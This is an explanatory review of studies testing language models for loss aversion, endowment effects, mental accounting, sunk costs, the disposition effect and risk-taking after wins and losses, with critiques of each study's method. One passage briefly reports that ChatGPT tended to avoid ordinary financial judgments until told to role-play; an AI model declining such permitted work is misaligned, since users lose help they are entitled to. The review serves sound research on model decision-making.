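People often state odds in words, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". They first estimated the probability each model assigned to each phrase. To do this, they had the model choose between a numerical chance of winning $100 and, for example, a "likely" chance of winning $100, and looked for the number at which it picked each option half the time.

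People take "likely" to mean a probability of about 80%. Qwen2.5-32B's choices imply 65%, GPT-5-Mini's 50% and Qwen2.5-7B's 5%. The models agreed more closely on the order of phrases like this than on the probabilities.

The researchers then ran four rounds with the five open models, replacing the percentages in the lotteries with phrases. Qwen2.5-32B's λ had been 1.21 with numbers, and ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 with words. Qwen2.5-14B's ranged from 1.92 to 2.85, and Mistral-7B's from 0.01 to 2.26. The paper concludes that models' sensitivity to losses changes when equivalent odds are written as words.

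The verbal odds weren't always equivalent to the numerical ones, though. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but the model's earlier choices implied probabilities of 46% and 97.5% for these phrases, or about 32% and 68% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The fit used the rescaled odds, but the lottery was still different from the one with 10% and 90% odds.

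The first round is the most revealing because it changed only lotteries with no possible loss, so λ should have stayed the same. Instead, Mistral-7B's λ fell from 0.57 to 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.01 to 4.00, with a confidence interval covering the whole search range. The fit estimates all three parameters together, so a change in one kind of question can also change λ. The prompts also included the model's recent choices, so new answers about gains may have affected its answers about losses.

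### Loss aversion and decisiveness

Under Wang and colleagues' rule, an option that is ahead by 1 unit of value always gets 73% of the choices. But some choosers reliably pick the higher-value option even when the difference is small, while others answer almost at random. Many researchers therefore multiply the difference in value by a decisiveness parameter, μ. Without μ, the randomness affects the estimates of the other parameters, and an erratic model can appear to have an unusual α or λ.

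When both options are losses, μ and λ can't be estimated separately, because λ multiplies both values and the rule contains only the product μ × λ. A chooser with μ = 1 and λ = 2 is predicted to make the same choices as one with μ = 2 and λ = 1. Ge and colleagues used only gambles that were pure gains or pure losses, so they estimated decisiveness separately for gains and losses and treated the ratio of the loss estimate to the gain estimate as a stand-in for loss aversion. A high ratio means that a model chooses more consistently between losses than between gains, but it doesn't mean that the model would turn down a coin flip that risks a loss for a good prize.

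A perfectly decisive model's λ is also hard to measure. Suppose the model accepts every coin flip whose gain is larger than its loss and refuses all others, including those where the two are equal. Any λ slightly above 1 predicts all of these choices, so the exact estimate depends on which amounts the experimenter offered.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models coin flips with gains and losses between $5 and $14, measured how strongly each amount affected acceptance, and took λ as the ratio of the two effects. The measurement failed in two further ways. For several models with reasoning switched off, a larger loss made acceptance more likely, so the ratio was meaningless. Qwen3-4B refused every flip when prompted to act afraid, so there was no boundary to measure between accepting and refusing. With reasoning on and no emotional prompt, the Qwen3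 models had a λ of about 1.

### Ten models in 2026

The most careful estimates come from Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg, who published *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* in October 2026. They tested nine post-trained models and one base model. In each of 30 runs, a post-trained model made 90 choices between a coin flip and a sure amount, with stakes between £0.20 and £12. In a third of the flips the model could either win or lose money, in a third it could only win, and in a third it could only lose.

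Marks and Vollberg included a decisiveness parameter and took their main comparison of λ from the mixed flips alone. The last column of the table below uses their parameters to calculate the prize at which a model would accept a flip half the time if it could lose £5. For the median student of 1992, that prize would be about £12.60.

| Model | λ | R² over all choices | Prize needed against a £5 loss |
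|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.21 | £2.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.03 | 0.25 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.03 | 0.81 | £5.10 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.04 | 0.71 | £5.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.65 | £5.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.73 | £5.30 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.08 | 0.66 | £5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.46 | £5.50 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.59 | −0.13 | £8.70 |

Prospect theory fits worst for the two models with the highest and lowest λ. Llama-4-Maverick rarely gambled, whether or not the odds were in its favour, and its negative R² means the theory predicted its choices worse than its overall rate of gambling did. GPT-4o-mini gambled more than half the time even when the flip had the lower expected value. Among the other seven models, λ ranges only from 1.03 to 1.19, and in money, the possible gain had to be roughly 2% to 12% larger than the possible loss to offset it.

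Even this small margin may come from how the models break ties rather than from loss aversion. Five of the models took the flip at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the two options tied, most models usually took the sure amount. A model that calculates expected values and breaks ties by taking the sure amount will produce a λ just above 1.

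Marks and Vollberg tested GPT-5-nano and Kimi-K2.5 more closely. In a fit to all 90 choices, GPT-5-nano's λ was 1.005, with an interval from 1.002 to 1.010. The difference from 1 is statistically significant but far too small to matter in practice. A second study asked the same two models whether to buy a stock before a news announcement. In five of its six conditions, the models followed expected value so strictly that the researchers did not interpret λ, even though the software produced estimates with narrow intervals. In the sixth condition, λ was 1.007.

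### How strongly models rate gains and losses

The same models also rated how winning or losing each amount would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg treat these ratings as self-reports and draw no conclusion about whether the models feel anything.

When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini-3-Flash rated large wins close to the maximum of 50, but large losses only about −26. Llama-3.1-70B, a partial exception, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally. When people make choices, they usually give losses more weight, which is the opposite of the pattern in the models' ratings.

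The ratings also grew little with the amount. Kimi-K2.5 rated winning £10 only about 1.6 times as highly as winning £1, and GPT-4o-mini rated almost any win near the top of the scale.

Most of this disappeared when the researchers put all the amounts in one prompt. The ratings from GPT-5-nano and Kimi-K2.5, the only two models tested this way, became nearly proportional to the money. GPT-5-nano's bias towards gains disappeared, and Kimi-K2.5 now rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. When the models rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the results fell in between.

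Part of the change may have come from GPT-5-nano copying amounts from the list onto the numerical rating scale. In 25 of its 30 runs with the full list, it used the amount as the rating, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. But copying can't explain the whole change, because the ratings also straightened when the model still gave them one at a time.

Marks and Vollberg found no solid evidence that the models' ratings guided their choices, though a model that rates gains more strongly might be expected to gamble more. They tested a version of the choice rule that replaced money with each run's own ratings. Of the two models tested more closely, this version predicted choices better than the usual theories only for Kimi-K2.5, and only when it could see its earlier ratings. Even in that case, a theory based on money did better once each run could have its own parameters. The ratings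 version also fitted Llama-4-Maverick best, but that model couldn't see its ratings when it chose, and every theory based on money fitted its choices badly.

The base model, Llama-3.1-405B, had the gain bias too. Its average rating was about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. The bias appeared in 62% of its 60 runs, which suggests that post-training isn't the only cause. This result is preliminary because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment. The data come from an earlier version of the prompt that didn't state the 50% chance.

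### Selling prices and buying prices

The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more money for giving up an object than one would pay to get it. In the usual test, some people receive a mug and name the lowest price they would accept for it, while others name the highest price they would pay for the same mug. Sellers typically ask for more than buyers offer.

Loss aversion is one explanation for this. If an owner counts the mug as part of what they have, selling it is a loss and buying it is a gain, so a λ above 1 raises the selling price. But the effect and loss aversion can each occur without the other. Someone may value a mug more simply because it is theirs, and a shopkeeper who hates losing money may sell mugs without counting them as losses. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) lists ownership and loss aversion as separate causes.

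That early study also shows that the test is awkward for a model, which owns nothing. ChatGPT tended to avoid financial judgments, so the researchers told it to pretend to be an agent that could do anything and to take the perspective of a coin collector who finds a second copy of an extremely rare coin. Its answer then depends partly on what it has learned about how collectors behave. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a more general version of the test. It asks for the lowest selling price and the highest buying price of the same asset on an 11-point scale and measures the gap between them.

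Tak and colleagues asked models to price ordinary items, such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella, in dollars. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just received the item and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the other, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay. Every model they tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, gave a lower price as a seller than as a buyer. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89.

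This is the reverse of the endowment effect. The same model's λ of about 1 in coin flips doesn't explain it, because with no loss aversion and no attachment to the object, the buying and selling prices should be the same. The reversed gap could also be more costly than the human one. People with an endowment effect miss some worthwhile trades, while an agent that traded at Qwen3-4B's prices would buy an item for $7.89, sell it for $5.17 and be ready to buy it again.

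To test whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, the researchers tried one prompt in which the owner wanted to be rid of the item and another in which it was a gift that someone else had asked to buy. The average selling prices were $3.84 and $4.13, both well below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that post-training to be helpful makes models name fair prices where a self-interested seller would hold out for more. A simpler possibility is that the model starts from a typical shop price and adjusts it down when the prompt contains the word "minimum" and up when it contains "maximum". Asking both buyers and sellers for a fair price would remove those words and help separate the two explanations.

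### Whether a model has a λ of its own

Human estimates of λ also depend on the method. The 1992 students' answers gave two different figures within the same sessions, and Marks and Vollberg cite a recent meta-analysis that puts the average at 1.96. But nearly all of these methods put λ above 1, meaning that people weigh losses more than gains. For models, a change of method can move λ across 1, as it did for Qwen2.5-32B when words replaced numbers.

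Milder changes to how the choices are presented also affect λ. Kimi-K2.5's λ was 1.07 when it saw each choice alone, 1.18 when it could see its earlier answers and 1.28 when all the choices came in one list. The same changes had removed the bias towards gains in its ratings, so seeing more options at once made it slightly more loss-averse in both tasks.

The role a prompt assigns can also affect a model's loss aversion. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less loss-averse when it played a teenager, and slightly less so when it played a senior citizen. When it gave advice instead, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or the middle-aged. Telling it to be loss-averse had little effect, but showing it one worked example shifted its choices.

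It therefore makes little sense to treat loss aversion as a fixed trait of a model. A narrower claim holds up better, that most recent models weigh losses and gains almost equally when they see explicit odds and small sums and can work out expected values. That claim doesn't extend to other kinds of decision. Qwen3-4B, for example, is close to neutral in coin flips, but anyone who let it buy and sell mugs on that basis would lose money.

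## Separate accounts for money, sunk costs and purchase prices

Choices about coin flips and mug prices show how a chooser weighs a gain against a loss, but not which sums the chooser counts together. If money is fungible, a decision about the next dollar shouldn't depend on that dollar's label, how much has already been spent, or what an asset originally cost, though each of these often affects people's decisions.

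Someone who keeps labelled budgets won't spend leftover holiday money on repairing the car, even when the repair is worth more to them than the holiday. Someone who commits the sunk-cost fallacy keeps paying for a project because they have already spent so much on it, although they can't get that money back either way. An investor shows the disposition effect by selling shares that have risen above their purchase price and keeping those that have fallen below it.

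Mental accounts can explain each of these habits, but the habits differ in what can still be done with the money. Holiday money can still be spent, a sunk cost is gone, and a share that has fallen can still be sold at today's price. To test for one of the habits, an experimenter changes a single fact (the label, the past spending or the purchase price) and keeps the future consequences of each choice the same.

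### The theatre-ticket problem

The best-known question of this kind comes from a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Some people imagined arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket for a play and finding that they had lost a $10 bill, and 88% said they would still buy the ticket. Others imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another.

Both groups are $10 poorer and can see the play for another $10. The usual explanation is that people take the lost bill out of general cash but charge the lost ticket to an account for the play, so a second ticket brings the cost of the play to $20. This is the reverse of the sunk-cost fallacy, because having spent money on the play makes people less willing to spend more.

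*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* turns the problem into a scored test. The prompt asks the model to act as a manager. In one version, the manager has lost an investment for good and must decide whether to make another like it. In the other, the manager has lost the same amount in some unrelated way and must decide whether to go ahead with the planned investment. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios five times each, producing 1,000 tests. The model under test could reason freely before answering on a seven-point scale.

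The benchmark usually scores a pair of answers by dividing their difference by the larger answer. If a model gives 6 after the unrelated loss and 3 after the lost investment, its score is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. A positive score means the model's answers differ in the same direction as people's, and 0 means it gives the same answer after both losses. A one-point difference produces a larger score when the answers are low, so 2 and 1 score 0.5 while 7 and 6 score 0.14.

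The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 on this and 29 other biases. For some of the models, the table gives the three scores that bear on separate accounts.

| Model | Mental accounting | Escalation of commitment | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.12 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.84 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.82 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.34 | 0.10 | −0.75 |
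| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.04 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.38 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.73 |

(The published averages are 0.13, 0.07 and −0.69, slightly closer to zero because they include a baseline that answers at random.)

On mental accounting, 14 of the 20 models score between −0.15 and 0.15, so they hardly distinguished between the two losses. A few models distinguished between them strongly, but size doesn't explain which ones, since Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.62 and a much larger model in the same family scores 0.01.

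Even the high scores are ambiguous, because the benchmark replaces a theatre ticket with a business investment. Losing an investment may be a sign that a similar one would fail too, whereas losing a ticket gives no information about the play. A manager who won't repeat the investment may have learned from the loss, and GPT-4o's score of 0.74 could reflect the same caution.

The benchmark has no direct test of sunk costs. The closest is its test for escalation of commitment, or sticking with a failing decision. The prompt gives evidence that an earlier decision was wrong and asks how likely the model is to change it. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. The average of 0.08 therefore measures models' attachment to their own decisions and does not depend on the amount already spent. *CogBias* (2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that models recommend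 continuing a failing project when a prompt mentions sunk costs, but the benchmark did not test this.

On average, the disposition scores are much further from zero than the other two sets of scores, and they go against the human pattern. When asked which of two assets to sell, nearly every model preferred the one that had fallen. But the prompt gives only each asset's recent rise or fall, between 10% and 50%, not its purchase price. Expecting recent trends to continue would be enough reason for a model to keep the asset that had risen. Selling the loser is also common investment advice, partly because a realized loss can reduce a tax bill.

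### Other languages and rising prices

*Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?* (Leng, 2024), an early and broader study of mental accounting, tested models in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. Their answers fitted a human-like value function with loss aversion in Spanish and French, but not in English or Chinese.

Leng also examined how models combine outcomes. With the 1992 parameters, separate gains of $50 and $25 have a total value of about 48, while a single gain of $75 has a value of about 45, because of diminishing sensitivity. For the same reason, losses are less painful when taken all at once. So a person who wants to feel as good as possible should separate gains and combine losses. The models didn't do this the way people do. When outcomes were spread over time, they tended to keep losses separate as well as gains, except in English. They were closer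 to people on the timing of purchases, and in all four languages they distinguished between consuming something immediately and later.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, but the differences between languages are still a useful warning, because it is hard to call a preference the model's own if it depends on the language of the question. Choices in Payne's border dispute also differed between French and English.

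Researchers have asked newer models related questions about money illusion, the habit of judging money by its face value rather than by what it can buy. In a well-known example from 1997, one person gets a 2% raise when there is no inflation, and another gets a 5% raise when prices rise by 4%. The second raise looks bigger, but it increases that person's buying power by only about 1%.

In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave twelve scenarios from the 1997 study to six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The models generally answered in real terms, adjusting for inflation, and did so most clearly when the question had an objective answer. On more subjective questions, they agreed more often with the original human participants.

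That second finding doesn't necessarily show money illusion. If a question asks which of two people is happier with their raise, and people tend to be pleased by big numbers, the human-like answer may be an accurate prediction of how someone else feels. A model's own choice between two contracts would be better evidence of the illusion. The study is small and exploratory, but it is consistent with the coin-flip results for recent models, which mostly followed the arithmetic when a question involved any.

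### Money already spent

On the mental-accounting view, past spending matters because giving up a project closes its account at a loss, while continuing keeps the account open. Diminishing sensitivity also makes continuing easier. With the 1992 parameters, losing $100 lowers value by about 129 units for someone starting from zero, but by only 86 for someone who is already $1,000 down.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the sunk cost effect by comparing prompts with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The experiment also varied whether the prompt named the bias, whether the story was the textbook one or newly invented, and whether the model played an agreeable character, a disagreeable one or none. In each of the twelve combinations, the sentence changed the share of runs in which the model continued the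 project by at most 2 percentage points. Bose puts the human effect at around 35 points.

Prompt wording could influence the model in other tests. In the same study, telling it that it was in a framing experiment raised its framing effect from 2 points to 62. But the sunk-cost prompts already give the right answer, since they state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective. So a sentence about the past had little chance of changing the model's answer.

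Such a one-sided question can hide the effect of earlier spending, as results for the decision model Jev show. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* gave Jev a classic sunk-cost task from 1985 and an edited version of it. Jev refused to invest in all 2,000 runs, so its choices showed no sunk-cost bias. As with framing, however, the probabilities behind those choices changed. Earlier spending raised the probability of investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original task, and from zero to about 9% in the edited one.

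Those probabilities are small because the project was so unattractive. Going from 1% to 7% multiplies the odds of investing by about seven and a half. If earlier spending multiplied the odds by the same amount for a project that Jev was 40% likely to fund, the probability would rise to about 83% and the decision would change. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests testing projects that are close to breaking even, where people also find it hardest to know when to stop.

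Other evidence is mixed. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* cites a 2025 study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and a 2026 study in which the effect varied in strength and direction across models and conditions. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2024) found that Gemma 2 handled sunk-cost questions well, while Llama 3.1 did poorly across the nine biases tested.

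### Failing divisions and dead ends

In a task the psychologist Barry Staw designed in 1976, the participant plays a finance executive who gives $10 million to one of two company divisions, learns how that division did over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People gave the most to the division chosen first when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

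*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran the task on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model gave the division it had first chosen an average of $14.41 million if the division had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. When a predecessor had made the first choice, a failing division received slightly more, $5.18 million. Responsibility for the failure therefore made the model invest slightly less, whereas it makes people invest more. As an adviser, the model did not support an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division in any of 500 runs.

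Barkett and colleagues also report two situations in which the model did escalate. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, 99.2% of the pairs escalated, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. But the paper also reports these two percentages as the average share of the money that went to the consumer products division. If those shares were correct, the overall average would be about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%. These figures can't all be right, so the 99.2% is hard to rely on.

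The other situation cast the model as an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The prompt also gave the executive a divorce, a child's tuition fees and, most importantly, stock options whose value depended on the failing division. Someone with those options has a financial reason to fund the division regardless of past spending. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of sunk costs, though it may show that a model will act on the selfish interests of the character it plays.

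Effort, like money, can be a sunk cost. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents that answer questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. Before each run, the researchers inserted ten search steps into the agent's history. These steps pursued a dead end in one condition and were neutral in the other, with the same length and structure. They did not count against the agent's budget of twelve actions, so agents in both conditions had the same work ahead of them.

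After a dead end, eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 17.4 for GLM-5 and 15 for Claude Opus 5. For most of the others it was between 3 and 8 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. A neutral history reduced switching only for Qwen3-Next, so a long context can't explain most of the effect.

Describing the earlier steps as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. In Staw's task, by contrast, people escalate most when the failing choice was theirs. A simpler explanation for the agents' behavior is that language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so ten searches along one path make another more likely. If so, removing failed searches from the agent's history might help more than reminding it to ignore sunk costs.

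### One coin flip or a hundred

People who weigh sunk costs count money that is irrelevant to the decision. People who bracket narrowly judge each bet alone when they will face many, so they overlook relevant gains and losses from the other bets.

Take the earlier coin flip, which wins $150 or loses $100. One flip loses money half the time. Over 100 flips, someone with h heads ends up with:

150h − 100(100 − h) = 250h − 10,000

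The combined result is negative only if 39 or fewer flips land heads, which has a probability of about 1.8%. A loss-averse person who refuses each flip separately gives up an average gain of $2,500.

The economist Paul Samuelson made the contrast famous with a story about a colleague who turned down a bet to win $200 or lose $100 but offered to take a hundred of them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* bases its loss-aversion test on this story, but the test offers only a single bet, so it can't detect narrow bracketing.

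The design also has a problem in how it tests loss aversion. The alternative to the bet is a sure gain equal to the possible loss, so with $100 at stake, the model chooses between a certain $100 and an even chance of losing $100 or winning a larger prize. The bet has the higher expected value only if the prize is above $300, but the design requires only that it be above $200. Some refusals counted as loss aversion may therefore be correct choices of the option with the higher expected value.

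Checking results often can have the same effect as bracketing narrowly, since each check is a chance to feel a loss. Economists call the combination of frequent checking and sensitivity to losses myopic loss aversion. In 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested it with a bet that loses the stake two times out of three and otherwise wins two and a half times the stake. A single round loses money 67% of the time. Three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. People staked more when they saw their results every three rounds than when they saw them every round.

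*Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, a student thesis by Zhilin Wang (2025), repeated this with a language model and found myopic loss aversion both in people and in agents based on DeepSeek when feedback was frequent. Each bet gains about 17% on average, so an agent that maximised expected value would stake everything regardless of feedback. The DeepSeek agents were therefore not maximising expected value.

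This evidence comes from one thesis on one family of models. In the original design, people in the infrequent condition must also fix their stake for three rounds at a time, so they have less freedom as well as less frequent feedback. Because the experiment is well known, an agent might also reproduce its outcome from memory. A more convincing version would use new payoffs and let the agent set its stake every round, so that only the frequency of feedback varies.

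### Selling winners and keeping losers

Selling a share closes the investor's mental account for it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that while an account is open, people judge earlier gains and losses together with new prospects, which affects how they bet after wins and losses. Selling below the purchase price turns a paper loss into a realized one, so an investor who wants to avoid that will hold on to the share.

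Ouyang and Sui (2026) report in *Dissecting AI Trading* that language models do this too. They simulated stock markets with agents based on 14 models, usually with 20 copies of one model in each market. Every agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and was prompted to maximise its earnings over 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per round. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal odds, for an average of 0.7, and the market bought back all shares at a fixed price at the end. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout.

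For each round, Ouyang and Sui recorded whether each agent offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy, and whether the latest market price was above the agent's average purchase price. Agents were significantly more likely to be net sellers when they had a paper gain. Ouyang and Sui conclude that past purchase prices influence the agents' trading and that the models have inherited a human error.

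The problem is how the researchers define the purchase price. The agents didn't buy their first four shares, so the researchers assigned those shares a purchase price of 14, the same as their true value. Until an agent buys more, it has a paper gain exactly when the shares are overpriced, because both happen when the market price is above 14.

At a price of 17, keeping a share earns an average dividend of 0.7 per round, while selling it earns 0.85 in interest on the cash, so selling is better whatever the share originally cost. At a price of 12, the interest falls to 0.6 and keeping the share is better. So an agent that knows the true value and ignores purchase prices will still tend to sell at a gain and hold at a loss, and its trades will count as a disposition effect in the analysis.

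The two explanations come apart only after an agent has bought more shares at some other price:

| What the agent has bought | Average purchase price | Market price | Agent that avoids realizing losses | Agent that follows true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 14 | 17 | sells | sells |
| four more shares at 10 | 12 | 13 | sells | holds |
| four more shares at 20 | 17 | 16 | holds | sells |

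The last two rows distinguish the two kinds of agent. An analysis that pools all rounds mixes these rounds with ones like the first, where both kinds behave the same way.

Ouyang and Sui control for each agent's average forecast of future prices, and the effect remains. This rules out the explanation that agents with gains sell only because their forecasts are lower. But whether an agent should sell depends on how its forecast compares with the current price. An agent that forecasts a price of 15 should sell at 20 and buy at 12. Controlling for the forecast alone does not distinguish these cases, and the agent is much more likely to have a gain at 20. Comparing agents within the same round of the same market would solve this, because they all face the same price and differ only in what they paid.

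The measure also has a more mechanical weakness. Agents can't borrow, so one that has spent its cash on shares can only offer to sell. If it bought early in a rising market, it will also have a paper gain.

Ouyang and Sui say that the effect appears in all of their models, but some of their markets provide little data for measuring it. When every agent was a copy of DeepSeek V3, the price almost never moved from 14, so there were hardly any gains or losses to react to. Markets of Llama 3.1 70B agents had large bubbles, with the price typically more than 10 units from the true value. The size of these bubbles also changed with the wording of the prompt. Much of the evidence must therefore come from markets where prices were far from the true value, which is where selling at a gain makes the most sense.

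This may also explain why the market agents seemed to sell winners while the models in the benchmark preferred to sell losers. The benchmark gives no true value, so a recent rise is the main evidence available to a model. Ouyang and Sui's agents forecast that trends would continue. When the latest return was one percentage point higher, their forecast return over the next ten rounds was about 0.6 points higher. A model that forecasts this way would keep the rising asset in the benchmark. In the market, where the true value is known to be 14, it has a reason to sell once the price has risen far enough. Both patterns could occur even if the purchase price had no effect on the model's decisions. A direct test would hold the current price, the true value and the forecast fixed, and change only the purchase price.

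## Risk-taking after earlier wins and losses

Past results can lead investors to sell winners and keep losers, and they can also change how a gambler sees the next bet. Someone who has just won or lost $30 in a casino usually has about the same total wealth as before, so under expected utility theory, they have almost no reason to treat a new $9 bet differently. Real gamblers often do treat it differently, in four well-known ways.

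The house-money effect is a greater willingness to gamble after a gain, because the winnings don't yet feel like one's own money. The break-even effect is the special appeal, after a loss, of any gamble that could bring the gambler back to the starting point. Loss chasing is raising one's stakes after a loss to win it back. The realization effect is the tendency to take more risk after a paper gain or loss, which is still open, than after a realized one of the same size.

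### One bet, four situations

All four effects follow, at least roughly, from the value function and a rule about which results belong to the same mental account. Take an even chance of winning or losing $9, and use the 1992 parameters without probability weighting. For someone with no earlier result, winning $9 has a value of 6.9 and losing it −15.6, so the bet is worth

½ × 6.9 − ½ × 15.6 ≈ −4.3

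and they refuse it.

Now suppose they have just won $30, and the bet goes into the same account. The account will end at $39 or $21, which has an average value of 19.85, while stopping at $30 has a value of 19.95. Betting now lowers the average value by only about 0.1, because neither outcome counts as a loss and λ no longer matters. This is the house-money effect, although the curve only explains why the reluctance to bet disappears. The bet is still slightly worse than stopping, so someone eager to take it must have some other motive.

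If a person takes the $9 bet while a $9 loss is still open, the account will end at zero or at −$18. The bet has a value of −14.3 and stopping −15.6, so the person who refused the bet before the loss now prefers it to stopping. The value curve bends most sharply near zero, so a bet gains most when it could bring the account back to zero. After an open loss of $30, a $9 bet can't bring it back to zero, and the bet's advantage over stopping shrinks to about 0.2.

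The same arithmetic favors larger stakes after repeated losses, a pattern known as loss chasing. If the person takes the bet and loses again, they are $18 down. Stopping then has a value of −28.6, another $9 bet −28.2, and an $18 bet −26.3. The $18 bet has the highest value because it is the only option that could recover the whole loss at once.

Once the person pays the $9 loss and closes the account, the next bet starts a new account at zero and is again worth −4.3. Settling a $30 gain removes the cushion in the same way. The realization effect is the difference in risk-taking between settled and unsettled outcomes when the person has the same amount of money and faces the same bet.

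The derivation assumes that people add new results to old ones, which is doubtful for losses. If they did, diminishing sensitivity would make a $9 loss hurt less after a $30 loss than on its own. But in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman asked 253 people to compare the two, and 86% said the $9 loss would hurt more after the $30 loss. People may merge results mainly when the combined account could end near or above zero.

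### Results from people

*Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) proposed a rule for how people combine earlier results with new prospects, and supported the house-money and break-even effects with experiments using real money. Three questions from this line of work became standard. In the original results, 70% of people accepted a 50-50 bet to win or lose $9 after imagining they had just won $30, and 40% accepted it after imagining a $30 loss. When people were $30 down, 60% chose a one-in-three chance of winning back the whole $30 over a sure $10.

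Li and Feldman repeated the questions with 504 Americans recruited online. This time 28% gambled after the win, 17% after the loss, and 24% when they could break even. The order is the same as in the original results, but a majority declined each gamble. Imagined winnings may feel less like house money than real ones do. The questions also lack a version with no earlier win or loss, so they can't show whether a win makes people bolder than usual or a loss makes them more cautious.

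Other studies disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after a loss. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, traced the disagreement to whether the loss was final. People avoided risk after a realized loss and took more risk after a paper loss. Imas counts a loss as realized when money moves from one account to another, for example when the gambler hands over the cash.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the main experiment with 203 people. Each participant could stake up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One of the six numbers paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third throw, the experimenters either settled the earlier wins and losses or left them open, then compared the stakes on the last throw.

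People who were behind staked an average of 16 cents less if their loss had become final. This difference could be due to chance, and it is smaller than the 38 cents Imas had found. People who were ahead staked 22 cents less once they had received their winnings, a statistically significant difference. People who had not yet received their winnings almost never staked more than they had won, as though they were willing to lose the winnings but not the money they came with.

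The effect also depends on how the bet is skewed. The die game is positively skewed: it offers a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a small loss. Someone who has lost three stakes of €1 can win it all back by staking 50 cents on the last throw. With a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, they would have to risk €3, which is more than the rules allowed. When Merkle and colleagues ran the experiment on another 304 people, using symmetric and negatively skewed bets, they found no significant realization effect for gains or losses.

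In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019), people who mostly chose negatively skewed bets took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the results were final. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports a similar pattern in horse-race betting records. Bettors took bigger risks after gains, mostly with the money they had won. After losses they bet more cautiously, but still liked bets that would let them break even.

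Another problem with experiments on the house-money effect is that participants often gamble with money the experimenter gave them, so the effect of the gift can be mistaken for the effect of earlier wins. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates the two effects and finds that gifts clearly increase people's tolerance for risk, while earlier gambling wins do so much less reliably.

A human-like model would therefore bet more after a loss only if the loss was still open and a modest stake could win it back. It would become cautious once the loss was final.

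### Six models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, let six models play a slot machine that loses money on average. (The title refers only to behavior. They make no claim that a model feels a craving.) Each game began with $100. A spin won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average return on each dollar was

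0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

or a loss of 10 cents. A model that maximized expected value would stop before the first spin.

Every stake was $10 in half of the games, while in the other half the model could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,600 games.

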